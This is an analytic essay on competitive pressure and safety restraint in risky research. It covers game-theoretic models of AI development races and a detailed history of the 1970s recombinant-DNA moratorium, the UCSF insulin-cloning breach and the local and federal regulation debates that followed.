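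If each of *N* laboratories has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead with it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. This assumes that their errors are independent. If they all relied on the same study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would be close to 5 per cent.

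A credible promise from its rivals to wait may reassure a laboratory that fears falling behind, but it will not change the mind of one that sincerely but mistakenly thinks the work is safe. To correct such mistakes, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of the group share their evidence and reasoning. Members who cannot consult each other should demand stronger evidence before acting, since anyone about to act alone is probably the most optimistic person in the group. In one of their examples, where the typical error in estimating the benefit is 1, each member of a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four members, the threshold rises to 1.

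Under Bostrom and colleagues' general rule, the principle of conformity, people in such a position should act alone less often. The drawback is that some people who break with their colleagues are right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. The formula does not settle this, because it counts only harmful projects and omits the good ones that a cautious group might never try.

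Error and rivalry are often hard to separate. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. If rivalry also made researchers more willing to accept reassuring arguments, and this raised each laboratory's chance of error from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 20 laboratories would go ahead would rise from 64 to 88 per cent.

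### When regulation helps and when it may do harm

A funder's penalty helps in the two-laboratory example because both laboratories do better when both wait. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* when the same is true of an AI race with many steps. In their model, careful players pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Reckless players skip them and move *s* times as fast, but run a risk *pᵣ* of a setback that wipes out their gains. Conditional players start carefully and then copy what the other player did in the previous round. Players tend to imitate those who are doing well rather than calculate the best strategy, so successful behaviour spreads through the population.

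When the final prize is near and much larger than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds. Two reckless players finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones, but each keeps the gains only with probability 1 − *pᵣ*, so the group does better by being careful if *s* × (1 − *pᵣ*) is less than 1. When *s* is 1.5, *pᵣ* must be above 33 per cent.

The condition for careful behaviour to spread is stricter. Suppose a player is equally likely to meet a careful opponent or a reckless one. A careful player wins half the prize against another careful player and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless player wins the whole prize against a careful player and half against another reckless one, so it wins three times as much on average, before allowing for speed and setbacks. Caution therefore spreads only if 3*s* × (1 − *pᵣ*) is less than 1, where *s* is the reckless player's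 speed relative to a careful one and *pᵣ* is its risk of a setback. If *s* is 1.5, the risk has to be above 78 per cent.

When the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent, teams would be better off being careful but become reckless, so regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, they are careful anyway. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues conclude that forcing every team to be careful would lower welfare, because the group gains more from speed than it loses from setbacks. Adding more teams widens the range in which regulation helps, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless team, which then wins.

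If the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more, and careful and conditional players generally do better. Han and colleagues found that under some conditions in this longer race, players were more cautious than was good for them, and closer monitoring made them worse off.

The advice against regulation depends heavily on whose welfare the model counts. It averages the players' benefits and leaves out harm to outsiders. In the basic version a setback hurts only the player who caused it, and in an extension the players share the damage. A company may accept a 30 per cent chance of losing its investment, but few people would accept a 30 per cent chance of an epidemic so that a laboratory could finish sooner.

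In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers in a laboratory game behaved somewhat like the conditional players, responding to what their opponent had just done. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The volunteers' general taste for risk did not fully explain their choices. This supports the idea that falling behind makes people less careful, although a company's board may behave differently from volunteers in a game. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, however, a state that is behind does not use the risky technology until it catches up, provided the two are only moderately hostile.

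### Does a race exist, or do rivals only believe in one?

Most of these models assume that the first to finish gains far more than the second. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists overestimated this difference, and Askell and colleagues doubt that the assumption always holds in business. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and sometimes overtakes it. AI development may have no finishing line, in which case a lead is worth only as much as the company can earn before others catch up. If coming second were worth 1.5 points in the original game, a laboratory would do better to wait when its rival proceeded. It would still do better to proceed if its rival waited, so one of them might well run the experiment.

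The models also tend to assume that all laboratories agree about the danger. Suppose one laboratory thinks that proceeding alone would earn it 4 points, while its more worried rival thinks it would earn 2. The first proceeds whatever its rival does. The second would wait if the first did, but it can see that the first will not, so it proceeds too, for 1 point rather than the 0 it would get by waiting alone. Both therefore proceed, even though only the first was in a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading the first laboratory to worry more might change this outcome, but making the second slightly more worried would not.

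In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that AI developers may have misread their own payoffs. She first describes a conventional arms race in which building weapons costs 1 unit and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything both sides have is destroyed. Building alone now loses 1 unit on average, while if neither builds, neither loses anything. If the other side builds, joining in loses 6 units on average and holding back loses 10. Each side should therefore do whatever the other does, as in the stag hunt.

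With Grace's invented payoffs, the situation is a true arms race only while the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent. Above 90 per cent, neither side should build even if the other does. Grace does not claim that these percentages describe AI. She argues that nobody can assume that racing benefits even a purely selfish developer without working out the odds.

Grace also tried a more detailed model in which one developer's safety research makes its rival's system safer. In one case the rival spent nothing on safety, unsafe AI had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and a fully cautious developer had no chance of winning. The developer still did best by putting everything into safety, because half of the benefit of its research passed to the rival. Grace says that these models are probably not very good and that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer.

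A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, calculates how likely a disaster must be for two developers to have reason to wait for each other. The probability must be above 50 per cent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. One reader replied that winning might be worth far more than this to the individuals in charge, since someone who expects advanced AI to cure ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever. Such a leader may be in a prisoner's dilemma even if the public is not.

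The harm may also fall on different people. Developers have a selfish reason to avoid a disaster that would kill them along with everyone else. But if it would mostly hurt strangers, as many laboratory accidents might, racing can be in the developers' interest even when it isn't in society's. Grace's argument is therefore stronger for extreme dangers than for ordinary ones.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities racing to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that the cities are racing does not show that getting a horse inside first is a good idea. She objects when developers use the race to justify imposing risks on others or to dismiss an agreement as hopeless, because both arguments depend on developers actually having an incentive to race.

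A mistaken belief can create real pressure. If a laboratory in a stag hunt wrongly expects its rival to proceed, its best choice given that belief is to proceed too, and the rival then has a good reason to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe something similar in the missile competition of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, compared with its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

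## Did rival laboratories keep to the gene-splicing moratorium and the rules that followed?

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. Each laboratory able to do them had to decide whether to wait, without knowing what its rivals would do. Cook-Deegan found no known violation of this voluntary halt in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written in 1997 for a US bioethics commission that was considering human cloning. He did count two breaches of the NIH rules that replaced the halt, one of them during a race to clone the gene for insulin.

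### From Berg's pause to the moratorium

Berg's decision to suspend his laboratory's SV40 work in the winter of 1971 bound nobody else. In January 1973 he brought virologists together at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, but they mainly discussed the dangers of tumour viruses.

Gene splicing became the main worry that June, when Boyer told a scientific meeting that he and Cohen had made spliced DNA replicate in bacteria. According to Yi, Cohen had wanted to keep the result quiet until they published it. Some scientists there worried that others would use the method on genes from animal viruses. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of the National Cancer Institute and Dieter Söll of Yale, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an expert panel. Singer suggested that Berg lead it.

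The panel met at MIT in April 1974 and published its letter in *Science* on 26 July. According to Yi's summary, the panel asked scientists to defer two types of experiment: giving a species of bacteria antibiotic resistance it did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids. Scientists could still join other animal DNA to plasmids, but the panel asked them not to do so "lightly", because many animal cells contain DNA that also occurs in tumour viruses. The panel also asked the NIH to form a committee to write safety rules, and called for an international conference.

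The moratorium letter therefore still allowed a good deal of gene splicing. It would not have stopped the frog-gene experiment that led Berg's group to lose its priority in 1973. Morrow had chosen frog DNA partly because it was unlikely to raise safety objections.

The organisers invited 150 people to the conference at Asilomar in February 1975, including 60 from outside the United States and 16 reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until it was over. The participants decided that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but they kept a ban on some experiments, including some with plasmids. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow later complained that virologists had dominated the discussion, while the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. The NIH's new advisory committee met as the conference ended and adopted its draft statement as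 interim rules for federally funded research. The voluntary halt had lasted seven months. The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976.

### Why the moratorium seems to have held

Nobody inspected laboratories during those seven months, so the absence of known violations does not prove there were none. Cook-Deegan wrote his paper over two weekends and relied heavily on other people's histories. A laboratory could have done a forbidden experiment in secret and published it after the halt. But secrets were hard to keep in such a small field. When scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) broke the NIH rules in early 1977, the chairman of the university's safety committee had heard rumours through a technician by May, although the senior scientists had not told him.

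The small number of laboratories probably also made it easier to comply. While Cohen controlled the only suitable plasmid, a scientist who wanted to ignore the letter had few other places to get one. This does not explain why laboratories that already had everything they needed held back. Berg's group had made DNA containing SV40 genes in 1971 and could have tried putting it into bacteria at any time.

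The halt also required most laboratories to give up little. Those that studied tumour viruses had to forgo experiments they wanted to do, but most others could continue with different genes, and everyone expected a conference within months to decide what came next. Cook-Deegan compares the halt to race drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag. He thinks scientists would have broken the later rules more often if those rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically doubtful.

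The scientists most likely to win, including Berg, Cohen and Boyer, had signed the letter, which helped persuade others to wait. A laboratory that waited had less reason to fear that the leaders would use the time to get further ahead. In terms of the two-laboratory game, the signatures made each laboratory think its rivals were more likely to wait.

Dependence on NIH money only partly explains why laboratories complied. The NIH had no gene-splicing rules until the moratorium was ending, though scientists might still have worried about angering the agency that would judge their next grant application. The known breaches came after 1976, when the NIH had written rules and could withdraw grants. One would expect more breaches under those rules, because they covered more laboratories over more years than the moratorium did. Still, the NIH's control over grants was not enough by itself to ensure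 compliance. It was not always necessary either, because Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily.

According to Cook-Deegan, scientists held back at first because they were sincerely worried about the hazard, and soon also because they saw that a breach could turn the public against the whole field. If so, some of them had reasons for restraint that had little to do with their rivals. All these conditions were present in 1974, so we cannot tell from the moratorium alone which mattered most. The comparison with the later rules suggests it was important that scientists had little to lose by waiting. The scientists and the funder were largely the same in 1977, but the rules had lasted longer and there was more to gain.

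### The patent application during the halt

The scientists who had agreed to defer experiments went on competing for credit and intellectual property. The moratorium covered only experiments, so Stanford's patent application of November 1974 did not break it. Cohen had described the technique to the university's licensing office on 24 June, a month before the Berg letter appeared.

But the patent application started a dispute about who had invented the technique. Stanford's patent attorney asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors to sign statements that they were not co-inventors. Morrow refused, and so did Robert Helling, who had worked on the first of the Cohen-Boyer papers. As Yi recounts, Helling wrote that even the narrowest list of inventors had to include Morrow, Davis and Mertz as well as himself, Cohen and Boyer. Mertz's decision not to clone her molecules probably weakened her claim,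 but it was not the only factor, since the application also left out Morrow, who had gone ahead with cloning.

During the Asilomar conference, Helling asked Cohen about the patent application, and Cohen refused to discuss it. Berg already knew about it and worried that publicity might derail the talks on safety. Few participants seem to have heard of it. If more had, some might have concluded that Stanford was using the pause to secure its position, and they might have been less willing to trust the next request to wait.

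Cohen told the attorney that he would gain nothing personally from the patent and was cooperating so that any income from publicly funded research would go to the university. When scientists criticised the application at a symposium in June 1976, he said that Stanford intended to let companies use the technique only if they followed the NIH guidelines. This could have extended the rules to firms that the NIH did not fund. But Reimers, who managed the licensing, had conceded in August 1974 that the main safeguard against misuse was scientists' responsible conduct, not patent rights. Yi sees little evidence that patents controlled how anyone used the technique in the commercial races that followed. A few days after the symposium, Cohen told Reimers that he would not object if Stanford abandoned the patent.

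### The race to clone insulin

At the time, people with diabetes injected animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions. If bacteria could make human insulin, the supply would be almost unlimited. Three groups led the attempt. Howard Goodman and William Rutter ran one at UCSF, and Walter Gilbert ran another at Harvard. The third was Genentech, which Boyer and Swanson had founded and which worked with chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles. The two university groups began with the rat insulin gene.

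Gil reported in *A Scientific Race*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, that observers expected the winner to receive lucrative drug-company contracts and probably a Nobel Prize. Gilbert told him the pressure could be harmful but was also part of the liveliness of science. "I like to rush," he said. Gilbert exchanged information with the Genentech group, whose method differed from his own, but had lost touch with the UCSF group, whose method was similar. He explained that scientists whose work is close enough to discuss are also close enough to compete.

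A writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory found young scientists competing intensely over the insulin gene. She wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among them. This was one visitor's impression, and Boyer's laboratory was not the one that cloned the rat gene. But it had built the plasmid at the centre of the UCSF case, and it passed on the news that led to the breach.

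UCSF waited at first. Under the guidelines, scientists could put mammalian genes only into a vector that the NIH had certified as safe. A vector is a piece of DNA, such as a plasmid, that carries a foreign gene into a cell. At the start of 1977 the NIH had certified just two, and Rutter later testified that his colleagues had delayed their work, hoping to use a better one. They preferred pBR322, which two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed to make cloning easier and to spread less readily between bacteria. In December 1976 Boyer had asked the NIH to approve it.

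The table follows Cook-Deegan and the 1995 court decision that he reprints. Axel Ullrich, who did the insulin work, was a German postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's laboratory.

| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15–17 January | The NIH's advisory committee provisionally approves pBR322 but wants more data before the NIH director certifies it. Boyer phones his laboratory with the news, a colleague there phones Ullrich, and Ullrich starts work. |
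| 4 February | Ullrich and others learn at a laboratory meeting that the director has not certified pBR322. They make no new clones but continue to grow and examine the ones they have. |
| 1 March | An NIH official tells Goodman at a conference in Utah that nobody may use pBR322 yet. |
| 2 March | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the rat insulin gene. |
| 16–19 March | Rutter tells DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of the NIH, by telephone. They decide against a formal report and agree that the laboratory will destroy the clones. |
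| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria, according to the university's later report. |
| 18 April | The NIH certifies another plasmid, pMB9. UCSF says that Ullrich then used it to clone the gene again. |
| 9 May | Rutter submits a paper on the rat insulin gene to *Science*, naming pMB9 as the vector. |
| 23 May | Rutter and Goodman announce the result at a press conference without mentioning the breach. |
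| 7 July | The NIH certifies pBR322. |
| 30 September | *Science* reports that UCSF broke the rules. |

The date of the destruction is uncertain. In letters they exchanged in late March, Rutter and Goodman wrote that Ullrich had destroyed the bacteria on 5 March. If they were right, he did so before Rutter spoke to Stetten.

Cook-Deegan considers the original breach a mistake, and the parties to the later lawsuit agreed. Ullrich had been in the United States for only six months and did not understand that "approved" and "certified" meant different things. Peter Seeburg, another UCSF researcher, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone, apparently under the same misunderstanding. Universities often learned of formal decisions by telephone, because they were in a hurry and the NIH office in charge was understaffed.

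Competition may have contributed even to this mistake. The advisory committee met once a quarter, while scientists nearing a result worked around the clock. Ullrich told Rutter what he had heard, and Rutter agreed to the work without checking. A laboratory without close rivals might have waited for written confirmation.

The work continued after 4 February, and ignorance cannot explain why. UCSF's own safety committee reported that it had "no satisfactory explanation". The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

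The breach did not endanger anyone. Tests completed in May indicated that pBR322, used in weakened bacteria, was among the safest systems available. Cook-Deegan notes that pMB9, the plasmid allowed in April, was less safe and less effective. The designers of pBR322 had been right about its safety, but in January neither they nor Ullrich had the data to prove it.

Other scientists soon wondered how UCSF had moved so quickly. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. The first cloning had taken Ullrich about six weeks, but only three weeks separated the certification of pMB9 from the paper describing its use. Scientists can often repeat an experiment faster the second time, but the gap was short enough to raise suspicion.

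### What the courts concluded

The University of California patented the work and in 1990 sued the drug company Eli Lilly, which was selling human insulin made by bacteria. Lilly replied that the patent on the rat gene was unenforceable because the scientists had obtained their results with pBR322 and then told the patent office they had used pMB9. Lilly had a great deal of money at stake, but the lawsuit forced the university to hand over notebooks and letters that the 1977 inquiries had not brought to light.

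Gilbert, the former rival, testified for Lilly. He compared Ullrich's notes with the four pieces of rat DNA described in the published paper and concluded that all four came from the pBR322 experiments. The pieces began and ended in the same places as those in the notes, which was unlikely to happen by chance. Gilbert was hardly a neutral witness, but Ullrich and the university's own expert agreed that the match for one of the four pieces was unlikely to be chance.

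The letters between Rutter and Goodman also counted against them. They had written that they were keeping the purified DNA, and thought it acceptable to go on analysing it because any danger came from the living bacteria, not the DNA. Both men testified at the trial that they had destroyed everything, but in December 1995 the judge found this testimony not credible. He ruled that the laboratory had knowingly broken the NIH guidelines after 4 February and had used results from the forbidden experiment in its patent application.

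He also found that Rutter had not been candid when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 1977 that commercial interests had played no part. Goodman had contacted Lilly on 9 March, a week after Ullrich confirmed the clone, and met Genentech representatives three days later. According to his notes, Genentech offered money for salaries and supplies, shares and a consultancy. On 15 March he spoke to Genentech again and noted, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

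These notes are good evidence of motive because Goodman wrote them privately and at the time. But he wrote them after Ullrich had cloned the gene, so they help explain why the laboratory kept and used the results more than why it made the clones in January. They are also more direct evidence of a financial motive than of fear of a particular rival. The two motives are hard to separate here, since Goodman could sell the clone for a high price only while nobody else had one.

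The judge declared the patents unenforceable, reasoning that nobody could tell whether the university would have been the first to apply if it had followed "the rules to which its competitors were bound". The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, reversed that part of his decision in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997). The three judges said that pBR322 "appears to have been used", but they held that naming the wrong plasmid did not affect whether the invention deserved a patent, because the method worked with either one. They said it was "unfounded speculation" that the university might not have applied first if it had obeyed the NIH.

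The university still lost the case. The Federal Circuit agreed with the lower court that the patent on the rat gene could not cover human insulin, because the application described only the rat DNA. It also agreed that Lilly's process did not infringe a second patent, which covered the human gene.

The appeal court ruled only that the laboratory's breach of the safety rules did not make its patents unenforceable. It did not clear the laboratory of the breach. A laboratory that gains time on its rivals by breaking such rules therefore does not necessarily lose its patent. Any penalty has to come from elsewhere, such as the funder, which had imposed none in this case.

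### Moving the work and changing the experiment

Some competitors found lawful ways to avoid waiting. Maniatis moved to Cold Spring Harbor, where he was free of Cambridge's ban but still had to follow the NIH guidelines.

Gilbert's team used a P3 laboratory at MIT for about a year while Harvard finished building its own. According to Gil, the team developed a strain of bacteria there that made rat proinsulin, a molecule from which the body makes insulin. To work with the human gene, the university groups needed a P4 laboratory, the highest containment level. Although it was competing with other groups, Gilbert's team complied with this stricter rule by crossing the Atlantic to use a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British government research centre in England. Yi records that the team could clone only rat genes there.

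Genentech changed its experiment to avoid the NIH's high-containment rules for natural human genes. The NIH had imposed the rules partly because a scientist who cuts DNA out of a human cell may pick up other fragments, such as a dormant virus. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory and had seen regulatory trouble derail other projects. In February 1977 he approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at the City of Hope, who could build a gene from chemicals. An artificial gene contained no unknown fragments, so the rules did not apply. Riggs later recalled that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan".

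The group tested the approach on a smaller hormone, somatostatin, in 1977, and announced in September 1978 that its bacteria had made human insulin. Gilbert told Gil that the method was inefficient and would work only for small genes. Lilly still signed a contract with Genentech, and historians generally regard Genentech as the winner of the race. Yi argues that the result might have been different without the safety rules that came out of Asilomar. The rules slowed the university groups' work on natural genes and gave Genentech a reason to find another method.

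One can distinguish lawful relocation from evasion by asking whether the safeguard still served its purpose. A scientist who moves from a city with a ban to a laboratory that meets the national standard still works under the national safeguards. Genentech's use of an artificial gene removed the particular hazard that the rule addressed. Evasion leaves the hazard in place and removes the check on it, usually with some concealment. By this test, the first weeks at UCSF were a mistake, and the continued use of the clones after 4 February was evasion, even though the plasmid later proved safe.

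### The Thomas and Cline cases

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had served on the committee that wrote the NIH guidelines, but he openly said he thought the dangers were imaginary. Soon after the UCSF story broke, an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. This led to press coverage and a Senate hearing, and the NIH put his recombinant DNA grants on hold for five months.

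Investigators at Harvard and the NIH concluded that Thomas's laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout, and his colleagues said the same. Cook-Deegan blames the missing agreement on confused paperwork, for which Thomas, Harvard and the NIH shared responsibility. The case suggests that a scientist who rejected the reasons for the rules could still comply with them, and it does not show that competition led him to break them.

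Thomas used the fear of losing money to press Harvard's safety committee, telling it that the NIH was holding up his grants until the committee approved his laboratory for a higher level of containment. He later admitted he had "misspoken". Cook-Deegan considers this an unethical attempt to hurry the committee. The episode is also a reason to be cautious about institutions' claims that safety rules are costing them grants, since a scientist who wants quick approval benefits from making such a claim.

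Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules deliberately. In July 1980 he put cells treated with recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, who had thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. UCLA's ethics board had been considering his proposal for 14 months and rejected it the day after he finished treating the second patient. All four outside experts had called the experiment premature.

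To satisfy the board, Cline had earlier proposed cutting up the DNA before using it, so that it would no longer count as recombinant and the university's biosafety committee would have no say. This resembled Genentech's solution, but Genentech's change had removed a hazard, whereas Cline's arguably made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to help the patient. He then used recombinant DNA anyway, after telling the patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not.

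The case shows signs of rivalry. Cline resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors, and he persuaded the board to let him reject direct competitors as reviewers. Cook-Deegan concludes that priority and fame are "powerfully seductive". But he does not report that any other group was about to treat patients, or that Cline feared losing a particular race. Cline said he had acted in the patients' interests. Cook-Deegan doubts this because Cline had misled the patients, had never tested the procedure in animals and had less exotic treatments available. Still, a scientist can want to be first without having a close rival, so Cline might have gone ahead even if every competitor had promised to wait.

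Cline lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to his applications for NIH funding. Word of the experiment had spread among blood researchers over the summer. W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who hoped to develop gene therapy himself, heard about it and told the ethicist at the NIH's hospital, who telephoned Cline. Cline denied everything. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story that October.

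## How did the fear of falling behind shape the regulation of gene splicing?

A university that wanted to compete in the riskier kinds of gene splicing first needed a laboratory that met the NIH's safety rules. In 1976 the University of Michigan and Harvard were both preparing laboratories at P3, the second-highest containment level, and both had opponents who thought the work too dangerous to do in a town. Michigan got its approval that May. Harvard faced a seven-month city ban, and afterwards asked Congress to stop cities from imposing such bans.

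### Michigan's decision

The University of Michigan expected to spend $306,631 on bringing three laboratories up to the government's standard. The student newspaper, The Michigan Daily (1976), reported that the university's governing board, the Regents, agreed in November 1975 to pay if the researchers did not get the money from the National Cancer Institute. Petitions followed, and in December the Regents agreed to wait until the public had discussed the matter.

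Committee B, a group of 11 faculty members, studied the question for six months and recommended in March 1976 that the work go ahead under the NIH's draft rules. Its 54-page report listed four dangers: infection, unexpected toxicity, damage to ecosystems and deliberate misuse. The committee admitted to "some uneasiness" about the small remaining risk, but argued that doing nothing could have equally unpredictable consequences. The only dissenter, the historian Shaw Livermore, doubted that society could manage the power to alter life. At a public forum that month, Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, said that asking gene splicers about the benefits of their research was like asking a vinyl chloride manufacturer about vinyl chloride.

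The Regents voted on 21 May. One of them, Paul Brown, wanted to wait another month to hear two more scientists who opposed the research, but he lost by four votes to three. The board then approved the work by six to one, with Gerald Dunn voting against because he wanted more public discussion. According to The Michigan Daily's *Regents approve DNA research* (1976), the board required the researchers to report on safety at least once a year and to get its specific approval for any high-risk experiment.

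Accounts of the Michigan debate contain few arguments about losing grants, faculty or standing to other universities. None of the reasons the Regents gave in the newspaper's report concerned rivals. David Laro said that to deny the legitimate pursuit of knowledge was to deny the spirit of the university, and others said they had heard enough from both sides.

The clearest argument about rivalry came from a journalist a year later. *Gene splicing a biological a bomb?* (Stars and Stripes, 1977) reported that Michigan had fallen from fourth place in 1970 to tenth in 1974 in a national ranking of federally funded programmes. Two of its scientists, David Jackson and Robert Helling, were its best hope of leading a major new field. The journalist asked what would prevent others from taking Michigan's place if it did not take up the research, but did not attribute this worry to any named official.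 In *Two Ways To End The World*, written for the Ann Arbor Sun, the freelance writer Martin Porter accused the Regents of protecting the university's reputation as the "Research Capital of the Midwest". He opposed the decision and offered no evidence of the Regents' thinking.

University officials may have worried about the university's ranking but not mentioned it, because doing so would have sounded selfish in a debate about epidemics. Still, the Regents did not act as if they feared falling behind. They postponed their decision in December and again in April, the second time against the administration's advice.

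The opponents then turned to the city council. Ann Arbor's mayor, Albert Wheeler, was a microbiology professor at Michigan. He was very worried about gene splicing, but he did not want a partisan debate on such a complex subject, and the city left the decision to the university. Michigan's scientists therefore faced no city ban that could have put them behind other NIH-funded laboratories.

### The Cambridge ban and the citizens' board

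An article in the Boston Phoenix on 8 June 1976 drew attention to Harvard's planned P3 laboratory, and Cambridge's mayor, Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June, which turned out to be the day the NIH issued its guidelines. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium in July and later extended it. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* puts the extension at three months, but the Crimson's 1978 account gives four, which fits better with the moratorium's end in February 1977. Science for the People describes the moratorium as a ban on P3 and P4 work only. If so, simpler experiments could continue.

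The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it. The city manager chose residents with no personal or professional interest in the research, including a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, an engineer and a homemaker. The first chairman, who was also the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The board visited laboratories and heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. It also staged a debate between David Baltimore and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research.

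In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research proceed under rules stricter than the NIH's. It wanted stronger safety committees in the universities, a committee for the whole city, checks for escaped vectors, and studies of residents' health. It also asked the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to industry and keep a register of people who worked with recombinant DNA, so that researchers could detect diseases that took years to appear. The council adopted almost all of its recommendations in February. Science for the People called the new rules significantly stricter than the NIH's, and The Harvard Crimson called them only slightly stricter. The rules added monitoring and supervision but did not stop the P3 work that Harvard wanted to do.

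Harvard's scientists complained that rivals had moved ahead during the ban, and they cited a discovery at the University of California. It was probably the rat insulin gene, since UCSF announced that result in May 1977. If so, the UCSF team had broken the NIH's rules, so the ban was only part of the reason Harvard fell behind. Harvard's P3 laboratory was also still unfinished.

Sheldon Krimsky, a member of the review board, thought the citizens on it had recognised that academic science had become an industry. Researchers and their institutions, he wrote in Science for the People, "compete for ever more scarce federal dollars". The board had the narrower task of judging the immediate danger to public health, and its recommendations dealt with safeguards. Krimsky offered no example of a scientist who had taken a risk to win a grant, but his remark helps explain why the board was unwilling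 to rely on assurances from people whose grants depended on the work.

### Harvard asks for one national rule

Other towns, including San Diego and Princeton, began to consider their own restrictions. Berg travelled the country to advise city councils and university boards, hoping to prevent what he called "pre-emptive strikes" against the research.

Harvard wanted Congress to pass a law that would override stricter state or local rules, which is known as preemption. The same demand has since arisen over state laws on AI. The Harvard Crimson reported in June 1978 that Harvard and two other universities had formed a loose group called "Friends of DNA", which sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. It hired Nan Nixon to represent it in Washington, and she later registered as a lobbyist. Congressional staff described Harvard's lobbying as arrogant and aggressive, though Harvard's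 administrators disagreed.

Michael Brewer, who handled the university's relations with government, gave its reasons. He said that overlapping federal and local rules created red tape and confusion over enforcement, and that uniform standards would also let researchers choose a university without considering local regulations.

If scientists choose universities partly for their local rules, a university in a strict city will lose some of them to rival institutions elsewhere. Harvard had already lost Maniatis to Cold Spring Harbor this way.

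Harvard was willing to accept a law that made the rules uniform by extending the NIH guidelines to everyone. This suggests that it minded being singled out more than it minded regulation. But a university that simply wanted lighter rules would also have asked Congress to preempt local rules, since the national standard was less demanding than the Cambridge one. Harvard's response to a national rule as strict as Cambridge's could have helped tell the two motives apart, but Congress never offered it that choice.

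### Why the federal bills failed

Paul Rogers, a Democrat from Florida, sponsored the main bill in the House of Representatives. Harvard withdrew its support when an amendment weakened the bill's strong preemption clause. Harley Staggers, a senior member of the House committee handling the bill, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new one. Staff found procedural errors in Harvard's draft, so Rogers wrote another version. It restored the strong clause, under which a city that wanted stricter rules would have had to apply to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, who headed the NIH's parent department. The committee approved this version.

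Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts wanted to let local governments set stricter rules. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), his bill proposed a national commission of 11 members, most of them nonscientists, to license and regulate laboratories. Senate aides expected the bill to fail unless it included some preemption of local rules, and by June 1978 people in Congress were saying that Kennedy might withdraw it. The White House had at first proposed a bill without preemption, and an aide said it would hate to override Cambridge's compromise. By that summer, the White House was willing to accept a moderate preemption clause.

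Kennedy and another senator, Adlai Stevenson III, also looked for an alternative to a new law. They asked the department to use its existing public health powers to impose the NIH guidelines on everyone. The department replied that its lawyers thought this might exceed the Secretary's authority. Hale Champion, the official who signed the letter, had previously been Harvard's financial vice president, although he gave a legal reason and did not mention the university's interests.

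Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but none became law. Harvard's refusal to accept a bill without strong preemption and Kennedy's insistence on local control both contributed to the deadlock. Many scientists opposed legislation altogether. Berg told Congress that rules on the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and discourage young scientists from entering the field. He was worried about harm to the whole field rather than about one laboratory losing to another.

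The bills failed, so Harvard did not get preemption and Cambridge kept its ordinance, the country's first local law on genetic experiments. Cambridge Day credits the 1976 debate with the later growth of biotechnology companies in Kendall Square, next to MIT. The companies may have come mainly to be near the universities, and most arrived after the national rules had loosened, but Cambridge's extra rules evidently did not keep them away.

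### Companies outside the guidelines

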